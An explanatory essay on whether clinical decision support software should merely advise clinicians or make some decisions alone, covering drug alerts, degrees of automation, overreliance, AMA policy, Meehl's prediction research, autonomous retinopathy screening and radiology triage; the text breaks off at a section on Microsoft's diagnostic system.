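# Should clinical decision support assist clinicians or replace their judgement?

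## What clinical decision support is and what an assistive role means

A clinical decision support system is software that uses information about a particular patient to produce advice or a decision about that patient's care. Clinicians meet it in the electronic health record, on the prescribing screen, beside the scanner and, more and more, on their phones. The advice may concern a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. The definition takes in decisions as well as advice because people disagree about whether the software should ever make them. (American device law uses a narrower definition for the software it exempts from regulation.)

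Clinical decision support gives information specific to a particular patient. A physician who enters a patient's age, kidney function and other medicines and gets back a dose for that patient is using decision support, while one who looks up the usual dose of a drug is consulting a reference work.

### The main kinds

The most familiar kind of clinical decision support is the drug alert. Pharmacists and physicians write rules of the form "if the patient takes drug X and someone orders drug Y, warn the prescriber", and the software checks each new order against the patient's medication list. A standard example is warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which slows the breakdown of warfarin and so raises the risk of bleeding. The weak point is that the medication list may be incomplete. If another hospital prescribed the warfarin and nobody recorded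 it, no warning appears.

Risk scores instead estimate a probability. A sepsis score, for example, uses a hospital patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the chance that the patient has, or will soon have, sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers usually derive the formula from the records of past patients. The hospital then picks a threshold above which staff get an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms.

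Image-reading software applies the same kind of statistical learning to pictures. One well-known use is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The software classifies a photograph of the back of the eye, and the result determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

The newest kind is the language model that answers clinical questions. A physician types a question in ordinary words ("which antibiotic for a urinary infection in a patient on warfarin with poor kidneys?") and gets a written answer. Many of the medical products first retrieve relevant literature and have the model use it to write the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Unlike alerts, these systems usually respond only when someone asks a question.

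Physicians have quickly adopted OpenEvidence, a question-answering platform for clinicians. In October 2026 Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study of its use in the medical journal JAMA. From January 2024 to June 2026 the platform received about 271 million questions from 952,008 verified clinicians in the United States, of whom 556,200 were physicians, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Of the queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better because of them.

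In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered AI tools of every sort, more than 80% of 1,692 physicians said they use AI at work. Much of that use is paperwork, though. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports that 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to document visits and billing, and only 17% for help with diagnosis. The 39% figure is a better guide to the use of AI for decision support than the overall figure.

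### Where the assistive norm came from

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wants AI that will "enhance—not replace—physicians", as O'Reilly quotes him. A physicians' association might be expected to take this view, but people who built the early diagnostic programs reached it decades ago, partly because they saw their own programs go unused.

From the beginning, clinical decision support was meant to assist clinicians. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall that Schwartz called in the early 1970s for computers to augment medical reasoning. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford University in that decade, used if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for patients with serious infections. It only gave advice, and it was never used in routine care.

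INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program begun at the University of Pittsburgh in 1971, aimed to cover all of general internal medicine. A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, according to Miller (2010) in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. The physician translated the case into the program's vocabulary of some 5,000 findings, typed them in, and then watched while the program slowly worked towards its diagnoses. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, named this arrangement, in which the physician looks on while the machine diagnoses, the "Greek Oracle" model. They argued that the model's ambition was one reason so few clinicians had accepted diagnostic programs.

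Their objection was partly practical. Miller writes that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard; they get stuck at some point and want help there. The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, gave them tools for that. A physician could enter fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count and within moments see a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. Or the physician could propose a diagnosis and have the program list the findings that fitted it and those that were missing. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes this as a change to a more "interactive and user-controlled approach".

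The other part concerned how clinicians reach a diagnosis. They take a history, order a test, wait, and sometimes try a treatment to see whether it works, rather than matching a finished list of findings to a name in one step. INTERNIST-1 could record that abdominal pain was acute, but not that it started around the navel and moved to the lower right within hours, as it often does in appendicitis. Miller concluded that computer diagnosis should be "only an adjunct" to the clinician's own.

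The practical objection is much weaker now, because a language model can take a case described in plain prose, including pains that shift, and answer in seconds. The point about diagnosis holds up better, since any system still depends on what somebody thought to ask the patient and write down. But it applies much less to a narrow task such as checking two drugs for interactions.

### Five degrees of control

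Clinical decision support software can display a fact, act on it, or do something in between. Suppose a physician orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection in a patient who takes warfarin, and the software detects the interaction. Its response can leave more or less of the decision to the physician. An easy way to compare the possible responses is by what the patient receives if the physician pays no attention.

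| Degree | What the system does | What an inattentive physician's patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Displays the interaction | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
| 2 | Recommends another antibiotic | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
| 3 | Preselects the other antibiotic on the order form | The other antibiotic, once the physician signs |
| 4 | Changes the order unless the physician objects within a set time | The other antibiotic, with no further signature |
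| 5 | Changes the order at once; a clinician audits such changes later | The other antibiotic |

In assistive use, the system informs or recommends, while a clinician makes each decision and can reject the advice. Degrees 1 and 2 clearly fit this definition. In autonomous use, the system's output takes effect without a clinician deciding that case, even if clinicians audit it afterwards. Degree 5 is clearly autonomous. People disagree about how to classify degrees 3 and 4.

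At degree 3, the software replaces the physician's choice of drug with its own, but nothing reaches the patient until the physician signs, and she can restore her original order in a click or two. It can be called assistive for that reason. However, if she signs carelessly, she sends the drug the software chose, whereas at degree 2 she would have sent her own choice. Whether she "made the decision" at degree 3 therefore depends on whether she noticed the substitution, which her signature doesn't show.

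At degree 4, a change takes effect without the physician's signature, but the physician can veto it. This is useful when the physician is in the operating theatre for the next four hours and the patient is safer if the change does not wait. The use is assistive for a patient whose physician read the notice and let the change stand, but autonomous if the physician never opened the notice, because then the physician decided nothing. A hospital that describes such an arrangement as assistive ought to know how many of the notices go unread.

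In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (July 2026), Dinc and Ardic draw the line between recommendation and execution. They discuss AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of steps. In their example, an agent asked to optimise a patient's anticoagulation looks up guidelines, assesses the bleeding risk, checks for interactions and recommends monitoring. In their view, such an agent may do preparatory work such as gathering information, but a clinician must explicitly approve high-impact actions. That test puts the line between degree 3, which is still a recommendation, and degree 4. It is clearer than most tests, but it depends heavily on what counts as "high-impact". For example, switching antibiotics is routine for most patients but much less so for one who takes warfarin.

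### Ways to go wrong with advice

Suppose the system recommends nitrofurantoin, another antibiotic for urinary infections, for a patient with healthy kidneys. This is good advice, but the physician has already dismissed a dozen trivial warnings that morning and dismisses the recommendation too. Any rejection of an alert or a recommendation is an override, and many overrides are correct. This one is an example of automation neglect, which means giving the system's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, so that correct advice goes unused.

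Suppose the patient has advanced kidney disease, in which nitrofurantoin works poorly and can do harm, but the software has no rule about kidney disease and still recommends the drug. A physician who accepts the recommendation shows overreliance, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong. Researchers also call this automation bias. The missing medication record can lead to the same error. If warfarin is not on the list, no alert appears, and a physician who assumes the prescription is therefore safe has also relied too much on the software.

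Errors of commission and omission describe what happened to the patient's care, not how the clinician treated the advice. An error of commission is doing something the clinician should not have done, such as giving nitrofurantoin to the patient with failing kidneys. An error of omission is failing to do something the clinician should have done. A physician may have a good reason to keep trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, such as bacteria that resist the alternatives, but the patient then needs a blood test within days to check whether the warfarin has become too strong. Failing to order that test is an error of omission. It can come from neglect (the system advised the test and the physician ignored the advice) or from overreliance (the system did not mention the test and the physician assumed nothing more was needed).

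Systems also make errors of both commission and omission. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) had specialists rate thousands of possible actions in real consultation cases. They counted it as commission when a system recommended a harmful action, and as omission when it left out a needed one. Most of the severe errors were omissions. These may be harder for a reviewing clinician to catch, because a missing blood test doesn't appear on the screen the way a wrong drug does.

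### A signature and real control

In each of the first three degrees, a physician signs the order. The signature gives the physician formal control, because the order needs their approval under the rules. Effective control also requires that the clinician have the authority to accept, change or reject the proposal, and the information and time to judge it. In this debate, "clinician control" properly means effective control.

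A clinician's signature on an order is valid even when the clinician has had little chance to judge the order. A junior doctor may have to phone a supervisor before rejecting the system's choice, and at three in the morning will often let it stand. The screen may show the new antibiotic but not the kidney results, or the clinician may have forty orders to sign at the end of a shift. Wu and colleagues see the same gap with language models, because developers expect physicians to review and take responsibility for every output, while the models cannot reliably indicate when an output is uncertain.

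The figures on OpenEvidence suggest that clinicians will often lack information. The share of questions outside the asker's own field ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Nonalgorithmic points out that help is most valuable on these questions, and that clinicians are least able to recognise a wrong answer to them. Clinicians' control can also weaken over time. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after regular work with a system, and a clinician who can no longer do a task is poorly placed to check it. In the AMA's survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills to AI.

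So the formal degree of control does not determine how much a clinician controls in practice. A physician at degree 4 who gets five notices a day, each with its reasons, may have more control over her patients' treatment than one at degree 2 who clicks through two hundred a day.

### Three positions

Those who favour clinician control think systems should inform and recommend, but a clinician with the authority, information and time to disagree should decide every case. Those who favour autonomy for defined tasks would let a system decide alone where the task is narrow, the system's performance on it is known and a clinician's review adds little. Those who favour direct patient access would give patients the system's advice or decision without involving a clinician. Before anyone signed a prescription, the woman on warfarin would enter her medicines and learn from the software that she should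 not take this antibiotic.

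## The case for keeping decisions with clinicians

Clinician control has its most organised defenders among physicians' associations. The AMA spelled out its version between June and November 2026.

### What the American Medical Association holds

In June the AMA's House of Delegates, the assembly that sets its policy, adopted the principle that AI should serve as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The AMA said the principle applies to clinical decision support and to health insurers, which increasingly use software when deciding whether to pay for a treatment. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs".

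The detailed terms leave more room for autonomous use than the principle suggests. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) lists what the delegates told the AMA to seek in legislation and regulation. Autonomous and semiautonomous tools for diagnosis, prescribing or managing care must work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and must have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. An autonomous system could meet these conditions. Suppose a physician directs a system to adjust a patient's warfarin dose after every blood test, and then looks at none of the adjustments. The system is working autonomously, but the physician did direct it. The AMA's wording doesn't settle whether one instruction at the start is enough direction.

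In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) published a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which sets out five enduring responsibilities of physicians. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) lists human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of technology among them. The framework also makes a concession, quoted in Advisory Board's *Daily Briefing* (2026): "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today." So the AMA can accept that software will read retinal photographs, but it wants a physician to remain responsible for the patient.

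In March, the American Medical Association (AMA) received a proposal, *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), for model laws that would stop AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care. It would also have barred the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state bodies that license doctors, from enabling independent licences for AI. In June, the delegates asked for a study of licensing. By November, the AMA had a policy, which it summed up in the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". It described the policy as a clear line between AI as a tool that supports healthcare and the practice of medicine. The states license physicians, so the AMA would have to press them to adopt its position.

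A month earlier the association had seemed more open. In its October framework for AI agents, it said that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). By that standard, a system with enough evidence behind it should eventually be allowed to make some decisions alone, whereas the refusal of a licence appears to hold however good the evidence gets. The two positions are compatible if a system can gain authority over a task without becoming a physician, much as a pharmacist may give vaccines without a medical degree.

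### The profession's interest

Physicians have income, status and authority at stake here, and the AMA exists to represent them. It also began work on the August framework with a good idea of the result it wanted. The first objective in the agenda that DiMe (2026) prepared for a working meeting in May was to "articulate the enduring, non-delegable responsibilities of physicians", so the organisers had decided before the meeting that such responsibilities exist. However, they invited people from government, technology and the patient community as well as physicians, according to the AMA's *Defining the physician’s role in the digital and AI era of medicine*.

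Physicians' interest in keeping decisions is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that those arguments are wrong. If it did, the case made by companies that sell autonomous systems would be wrong too, since they have an interest on the other side. Some physicians also argue against their own interest. Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and former White House health adviser, wrote with colleagues in JAMA in August 2026 that AI is, or soon will be, better than doctors at much of their work.

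The AMA's interest matters most where it offers its authority instead of a reason. When Owens put the JAMA article to Whyte, Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. The first reply is a definition, the second relies on a reluctance that may fade, and neither is evidence that patients do better when a physician decides.

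There is a better argument than that, with four premises:

- The clinician knows things about the patient that the record lacks.
- The right treatment depends on what the patient values, and a system may have fixed those values in advance.
- A second judgement catches errors.
- Someone must own the outcome.

The claim about catching errors is empirical and depends on what clinicians do when a system gives them wrong advice. The claim about ownership is moral. The premises about knowledge and values are partly empirical and partly moral, and most of the philosophical dispute is about them.

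### What the clinician knows

If the woman on warfarin has a urinary infection that resists the alternatives, a system may recommend trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with a blood test in three days. The plan is sensible given her record, but her own physician may know something missing from the record that makes it dangerous, such as that she stopped coming for blood tests when her husband fell ill, or that she halves her tablets to save money.

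The obvious objection is that a system can question the patient too. It can ask her fifty questions at midnight in her first language, which no physician with a full waiting room will do. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, recounts that in 2024 AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients by text, outscored primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria for a diagnostic conversation. Emanuel and his colleagues go further, claiming that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information from patients and at four other medical tasks.

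Defenders of clinician control can reply that the AMIE test was easy. The Northwestern commentary points out that the system had unlimited time and no real patients. A person playing a patient presents the case they were given, but a real patient may be too embarrassed to mention that she halves her tablets, or may think it doesn't matter. Clinicians also learn from what they see, such as a patient wincing when the doctor presses on her abdomen or looking much frailer than she did in the spring.

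Part of this argument will not last, because developers can test their systems on real patients, and a nurse can examine an abdomen and type in what she finds. The clinician's remaining advantage is having met the patient, preferably more than once, and many clinicians don't have it. A physician covering the wards at night, with forty orders to sign for people she has never seen, knows little beyond what is in the record. The argument therefore supports leaving decisions with a clinician who knows the patient much more strongly than with one who merely holds a licence.

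Clinicians discover what is relevant while they weigh the options, so Miller's old complaint about the "Greek Oracle" programs still has some force. A physician who already knows that a patient will not come for blood tests could enter that fact and have the system revise its advice, so knowing it is not in itself a reason for the physician to decide. But the price of tablets may not come up until somebody proposes an expensive one. A system that asks further questions as it goes could also find this out, so the clinician's advantage is a matter of degree, and it is smallest where the relevant facts are few and known beforehand.

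### Whose values

A system that ranks treatments needs some measure of what counts as a better result, even if it has every fact about the patient. Rosalind McDougall, a medical ethicist, made this point in *Computer knows best?* (2019), using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. If the designers choose to rank treatments by length of life, they have made a decision that belongs to the patient. McDougall worried that such judgements would be fixed and hidden. Using such a system might return medicine to the paternalism it had spent decades moving away from.

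Suppose treatment A gives a patient 20 more months on average, with constant nausea and exhaustion, and treatment B gives 16 months with few side effects. A system that ranks treatments by survival puts A first. But if the patient values a month on A at only a fraction *q* of a month on B, then A is worth 20*q* to her and B is worth 16, so B is the better choice whenever *q* is below 0.8.

Now suppose that the developers account for side effects by setting *q* at 0.9, the average answer in a survey. Treatment A scores 18 and ranks first for every patient, including one whose own *q* is 0.7 and for whom A is worth 14. Her physician sees "A, then B" on the screen and may well take the ranking for a medical finding, although it depends partly on how the survey's respondents felt about nausea.

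The 2026 position of the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, is that AI should promote, not replace, physicians' independent judgement and their "recommendations based on the patient's individual needs and values" (RheumNow, *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice*, 2026).

But physicians are often bad at guessing those values. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, a 2012 BMJ article by Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, collects evidence of this. In one study it cites, doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but 7% of the patients did. A physician who recommends A over B is also using a *q* that she has guessed, perhaps without noticing, and the patient can't inspect it any more easily than a number buried in software.

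A system could use each patient's stated feelings about nausea to rank the treatments again. McDougall called for something similar: "value-flexible" systems that respond to the individual patient's goals and help patient and clinician discuss them. Her argument therefore counts against autonomous use only as long as systems have hidden, fixed values.

One reply is that patients seldom arrive with a value for *q*. Someone who has never had chemotherapy can't say what a month of it is worth to her. She works that out by talking, and she may change her mind after the first cycle. Another reply is that physicians misjudge patients in different directions, so a second opinion can help, while a system with a bad setting misjudges everyone in the same way. But a shared setting also has an advantage, because a hospital can find the error and correct it for all its patients at once, which it can't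 do with doctors' individual guesses.

The point about conversation is the stronger one. It shows that someone should talk with the patient before such a decision, but not that a physician with fifteen minutes is the best person to do it. Justifying clinician control by appeal to patients' values is also risky, because if those values decide the matter, the patient has a better claim to the decision than the physician does.

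### Conceding diagnosis

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argue that clinicians should still decide what to do next. They accept that AI can match or surpass physicians at tasks such as diagnosing from written cases and health records, and they expect it to keep improving. Most older defences of the physician, by contrast, assumed that the physician was the better diagnostician. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes Parsons and Rodman's commentary, which appeared in the Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026.

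Parsons and Rodman's argument starts from a difference between diagnosis and treatment. A diagnosis is right or wrong, since a patient either has an infected heart valve or doesn't. A treatment plan has no correct answer of that kind, because choosing one means choosing which risks the patient should accept. Guidelines don't remove this difficulty because they rest on trials, and real patients often differ from trial participants. They have several diseases at once, live in difficult circumstances, or want something the trial didn't measure. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," Parsons and Rodman write, and they add that someone must answer for the deviation.

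Parsons and Rodman define accountability as bearing the risk of acting without certainty and answering for the result. They hold that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in how it turns out. Their position therefore doesn't support a hospital where physicians sign whatever the software proposes, since nobody there owns the decision in this sense.

The commentary makes a moral claim and a factual one. The moral claim is that a patient who is harmed is owed a person who will answer for what happened. No trial could refute this, and a more accurate system would still not provide that person. The factual claim is that a clinician who will have to answer for the outcome "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". That is surely true, but the clinician's decisions are not necessarily better as a result. A physician who fears a lawsuit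 may order a scan that the patient doesn't need, and one who expects to see the patient again may put off giving her unwelcome news.

Even if someone must answer for a decision, it does not follow that the clinician must make it. A hospital or a manufacturer could answer for a system's decisions, at least by paying for the harm, and the AMA has put forward a framework for liability. Parsons and Rodman would presumably reply that paying is not the same as having reasoned about the patient and being willing to face her afterwards. Many patients would agree with them about a choice between two cancer treatments, but fewer would want someone to deliberate at length over a routine check for drug interactions.

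### Autonomy with a purpose

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay by ethicists at the University of Tübingen, defends physicians' freedom to decide but distinguishes it from patients' autonomy. Patients may refuse a treatment for a bad reason or for none, because it is their life, but physicians have no such right to be arbitrary. Physicians are given discretion to promote the patient's health and well-being while respecting the patient's own autonomy and rights. General rules can't cover every patient, so someone needs the freedom to depart from them.

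This freedom therefore deserves protection only while it serves the patient better than the alternatives do. The Tübingen ethicists accept that if clinicians are shown to make a certain kind of decision better for their patients with AI support than without it, the physician "does not have the right to ignore it". She may still reject a particular recommendation, and may sometimes have a duty to, but she needs an argument that it is not the best course for this patient, and neither her seniority nor her dislike of the software is enough.

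They concluded in 2024 that physicians still needed the freedom to decide, given the limits of the tools then available. They also named three conditions for exercising it:

- **Information.** The physician knows enough about the system and its output to judge whether the output should guide this decision.
- **Competence.** She has the skills to bring the output into her own reasoning and into the discussion with the patient.
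- **Voluntariness.** Her workplace allows her to depart from the advice when she has good grounds.

A junior doctor who must wake a supervisor before rejecting the system's choice lacks voluntariness, and a physician whose screen shows the new antibiotic but not the kidney results lacks information. Deskilling would erode competence, which may be the hardest condition to restore. Where a hospital fails to provide these conditions, the case for leaving decisions with its physicians also weakens, because they no longer contribute the informed judgement that earned them their discretion. The ethicists conclude that designers and hospitals should build and use AI in ways that maintain that discretion. Someone who accepts their premises but finds the conditions too expensive to meet could conclude the opposite.

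On this account, the restriction on autonomous use is conditional on evidence. Lifting it for a particular task would require comparing outcomes that matter to patients when the system decides alone and when a clinician decides with its help. The answer may differ from task to task. The Northwestern commentary, which argues for AI "teammates" and against AI doctors, already accepts autonomy for high-volume, low-risk classification, such as reporting normal chest X-rays. The evidence also needs to be kept up to date. A judgement about the limits of AI in early 2024 is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, so anyone who relies on it now has to make the case again.

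Much of the case depends on who must produce the evidence, and the AMA puts that burden on the system. Henry reports that one of the AMA's councils told its June meeting that the long-term effect of AI on patients' outcomes was still unknown. A decent argument for caution is that a faulty system can repeat its error across thousands of patients before anyone notices, and clinicians who have lost a skill can't quickly resume the task. But if the system already makes better decisions, waiting also harms patients, and nobody demands the same evidence for leaving decisions with clinicians.

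Parsons and Rodman would not accept that the restriction is conditional, at least for treatment decisions, because they hold that no gain in diagnostic accuracy would let AI take over this work. But if a system deciding alone would prevent ten deaths a year that a hospital's physicians, working with the same system, fail to prevent, then by the Tübingen criterion, the patient's best interest, the physicians should let the system decide. Parsons and Rodman could answer that a count of deaths leaves out what each patient was willing to risk. That answer is serious for chemotherapy but weak for a dangerous drug interaction, which almost every patient wants to avoid.

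## The case for letting systems make some decisions alone

People who favour letting systems decide some defined tasks alone can accept the patient's best interest as the test, and they think some systems already pass it. They ask that a system do at least as well as usual care, meaning the care patients actually get from whichever doctor is on duty, after the usual wait, if they get any. Psychologists debated a similar question long before hospitals had AI.

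### Formulas and experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the case, perhaps with colleagues, and makes a judgement. The statistical method puts the facts into a formula, which always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, for example to predict which prisoners would stay out of jail on parole. Grove and Meehl (1996) recall in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study.

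Half a century of further research changed little. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, which still favour the formula because it costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer at any hour.

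The meta-analysis also bears on the claim that clinicians know things that aren't in the record. The experts did relatively worse when the data included an interview with the person. Perhaps a vivid impression distracted them from duller facts that were more predictive. Talking to patients can still be useful, but a clinician can't assume that meeting a patient improved her forecast.

All these studies are about prediction, and an accurate forecast of survival can't determine whether four extra months of life are worth the nausea from treatment. Formulas also need many past cases with known outcomes. Both limits are compatible with letting systems decide alone only on defined tasks.

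### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula can leave out an obviously relevant fact. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but a colleague learns that the professor broke his leg that morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the colleague should disregard its prediction. In medicine, the equivalent might be learning that the woman on warfarin has stopped coming for her blood tests.

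Letting clinicians override any decision can make results worse, because people see too many "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify overruling a system. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right, and ten of its 100 errors involve a real broken leg. A clinician who overrides only those ten raises the score to 910. But suppose she overrides 60 cases, the ten real ones and 50 that merely look unusual to her. The system was right in about 45 of those 50, so she corrects 15 errors and creates 45 new ones. The score falls to 870, compared with 900 for the system alone.

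Overriding a system's yes-or-no decisions improves accuracy only if the system was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, because overriding a correct decision introduces an error. In the example, the system was wrong in a quarter of those cases. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that experts who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

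However, accuracy isn't all that matters, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If correcting an error does *k* times as much good as a needless override does harm, overriding does more good than harm when *s* is above 1/(1 + *k*). The clinician who overrides 60 cases is right to do so if *k* is more than three. It could easily be that high if the system's errors kill people and her needless overrides only lead to an extra blood test. So the argument against a free right to override is strongest where both kinds of mistake do similar harm.

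Hospitals can also plan for exceptions they foresee, where a fact the system lacks would change the decision. They can give the system that fact, or list the facts, such as pregnancy or failing kidneys, that send a case to a clinician. This keeps most of the benefit of handling exceptions without asking a clinician to look for one in every case, which would use up the time that autonomy was supposed to save. Neither method catches exceptions that nobody foresaw.

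### When the alternative is no care

It may also be fairer to compare a system with the care patients would otherwise get than with a good doctor. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank in Texas, describes shortages and waiting times as "present harms, not hypothetical ones". A system that misses one case in eight is worse than a specialist who misses none, but it may be much better than referring patients to an appointment that most of them never attend.

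The argument from scarcity has limits that its supporters sometimes overlook. A shortage doesn't make a bad system safe, and a patient who is falsely reassured may stop seeking help and end up worse off than if she had not been tested. Scarcity also justifies autonomous use only where care is scarce, so a city hospital with plenty of specialists needs another reason, such as greater accuracy or lower cost. And a system that relieves a shortage at one stage of care can lengthen the queue at the next, as screening for diabetic eye disease shows.

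### Screening for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen adults with diabetes for retinopathy. It was the first system the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the back of each eye, and the software checks for more than mild retinopathy but doesn't choose a treatment. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should be screened again in a year. When the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result, and staff retake them or refer the patient.

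Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind the system, and colleagues reported its pivotal trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre, which had better images. The system detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity).

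About 24% of the people in the trial had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the system would find 209 of the 240 who had it, miss 31, and unnecessarily refer 71 of the other 760. About three in four positive results would be correct. If only 5% of patients had the disease, as might happen in a younger group, only about one in three positive results would be correct. Missed cases matter more than unnecessary referrals, but retinopathy usually develops slowly and patients should return in a year, so the system can often detect it at the next screening.

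In a randomised trial published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues tested whether autonomous screening reaches more young people with diabetes. They assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either to an autonomous eye examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist, with some education about why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the 83 in the second. Of the 25 people whose results the software classified as abnormal, 16 (64%) then went to an eye specialist.

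Suppose 100 young patients have retinopathy. Referral alone would bring 22 of them to a specialist. If the software detects 87, as its sensitivity in adults suggests, and 64% of those follow the advice to see a specialist, about 56 would reach one. By this rough estimate, the software would bring more than twice as many patients to a specialist, even though it misses 13 and we assume the specialist misses nobody.

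Much of this gain comes from having a camera in the room, and a clinic could get that part by sending the photographs to an ophthalmologist elsewhere. Autonomous reading adds an answer before the patient leaves and means no ophthalmologist has to read the normal images. The trial also measured completed examinations, not saved sight, which depends on follow-up care that software can't provide. Nine of the 25 young people with an abnormal result didn't complete the follow-up.

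### Dividing the cases in radiology

Radiologists usually use AI as a second opinion on images they read anyway. Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued in the journal *Radiology* in 2025 that this is often a poor use of both the radiologist and the AI. A radiologist who still reads every image saves little time, and a radiologist working with AI isn't reliably more accurate than the AI alone. They proposed giving radiologists and AI separate roles.

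Radiologists and AI systems can share the work in several ways. The system can prepare the case before the radiologist interprets it, or the radiologist can interpret it and leave the report to the system. In the boldest version, the system handles the cases on which it is reliable and confident, which in practice would mostly be normal images, and the radiologist reads the difficult ones without it. Some cases in between may still need both.

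The result depends heavily on the threshold at which the system may call an image normal. Louis Plesner and colleagues tested several thresholds in a 2024 *Radiology* study of 1,961 chest X-rays from Danish hospitals, 730 of them unremarkable. The software could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable images when set to catch 99.9% of the abnormal ones, and 52.7% when set to catch 98%. When it was set to catch as many abnormal images as the radiologists' original reports had, the software made a critical miss on 2.2% of the abnormal images, against 1.1% for the reports. A hospital would therefore need a stricter setting than one that only matches the radiologists' number of misses, because the software's misses were more often serious.

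The largest recent studies come from breast screening. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 on more than 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not. The software marked more than half of the examinations as normal, and the team calculated that if radiologists had not read these, little of the gain in detection would have been lost. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

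The Swedish MASAI trial avoided that problem by randomly assigning more than 105,000 women to two groups. In the AI group, one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones, while two read every mammogram in the control group. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in reading work. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appearing between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, so the reduced reading had not caused more cancers to be missed.

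MASAI is good evidence that software can decide where radiologists should spend their effort. It is weaker evidence for having no radiologist read a mammogram, because a person still read every one in both studies. Going from two readers to one is also safer than going from one to none, since the remaining reader can catch cancers the software ranked too low.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft has tested a much broader system, the AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It works towards a diagnosis by selecting questions and tests, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

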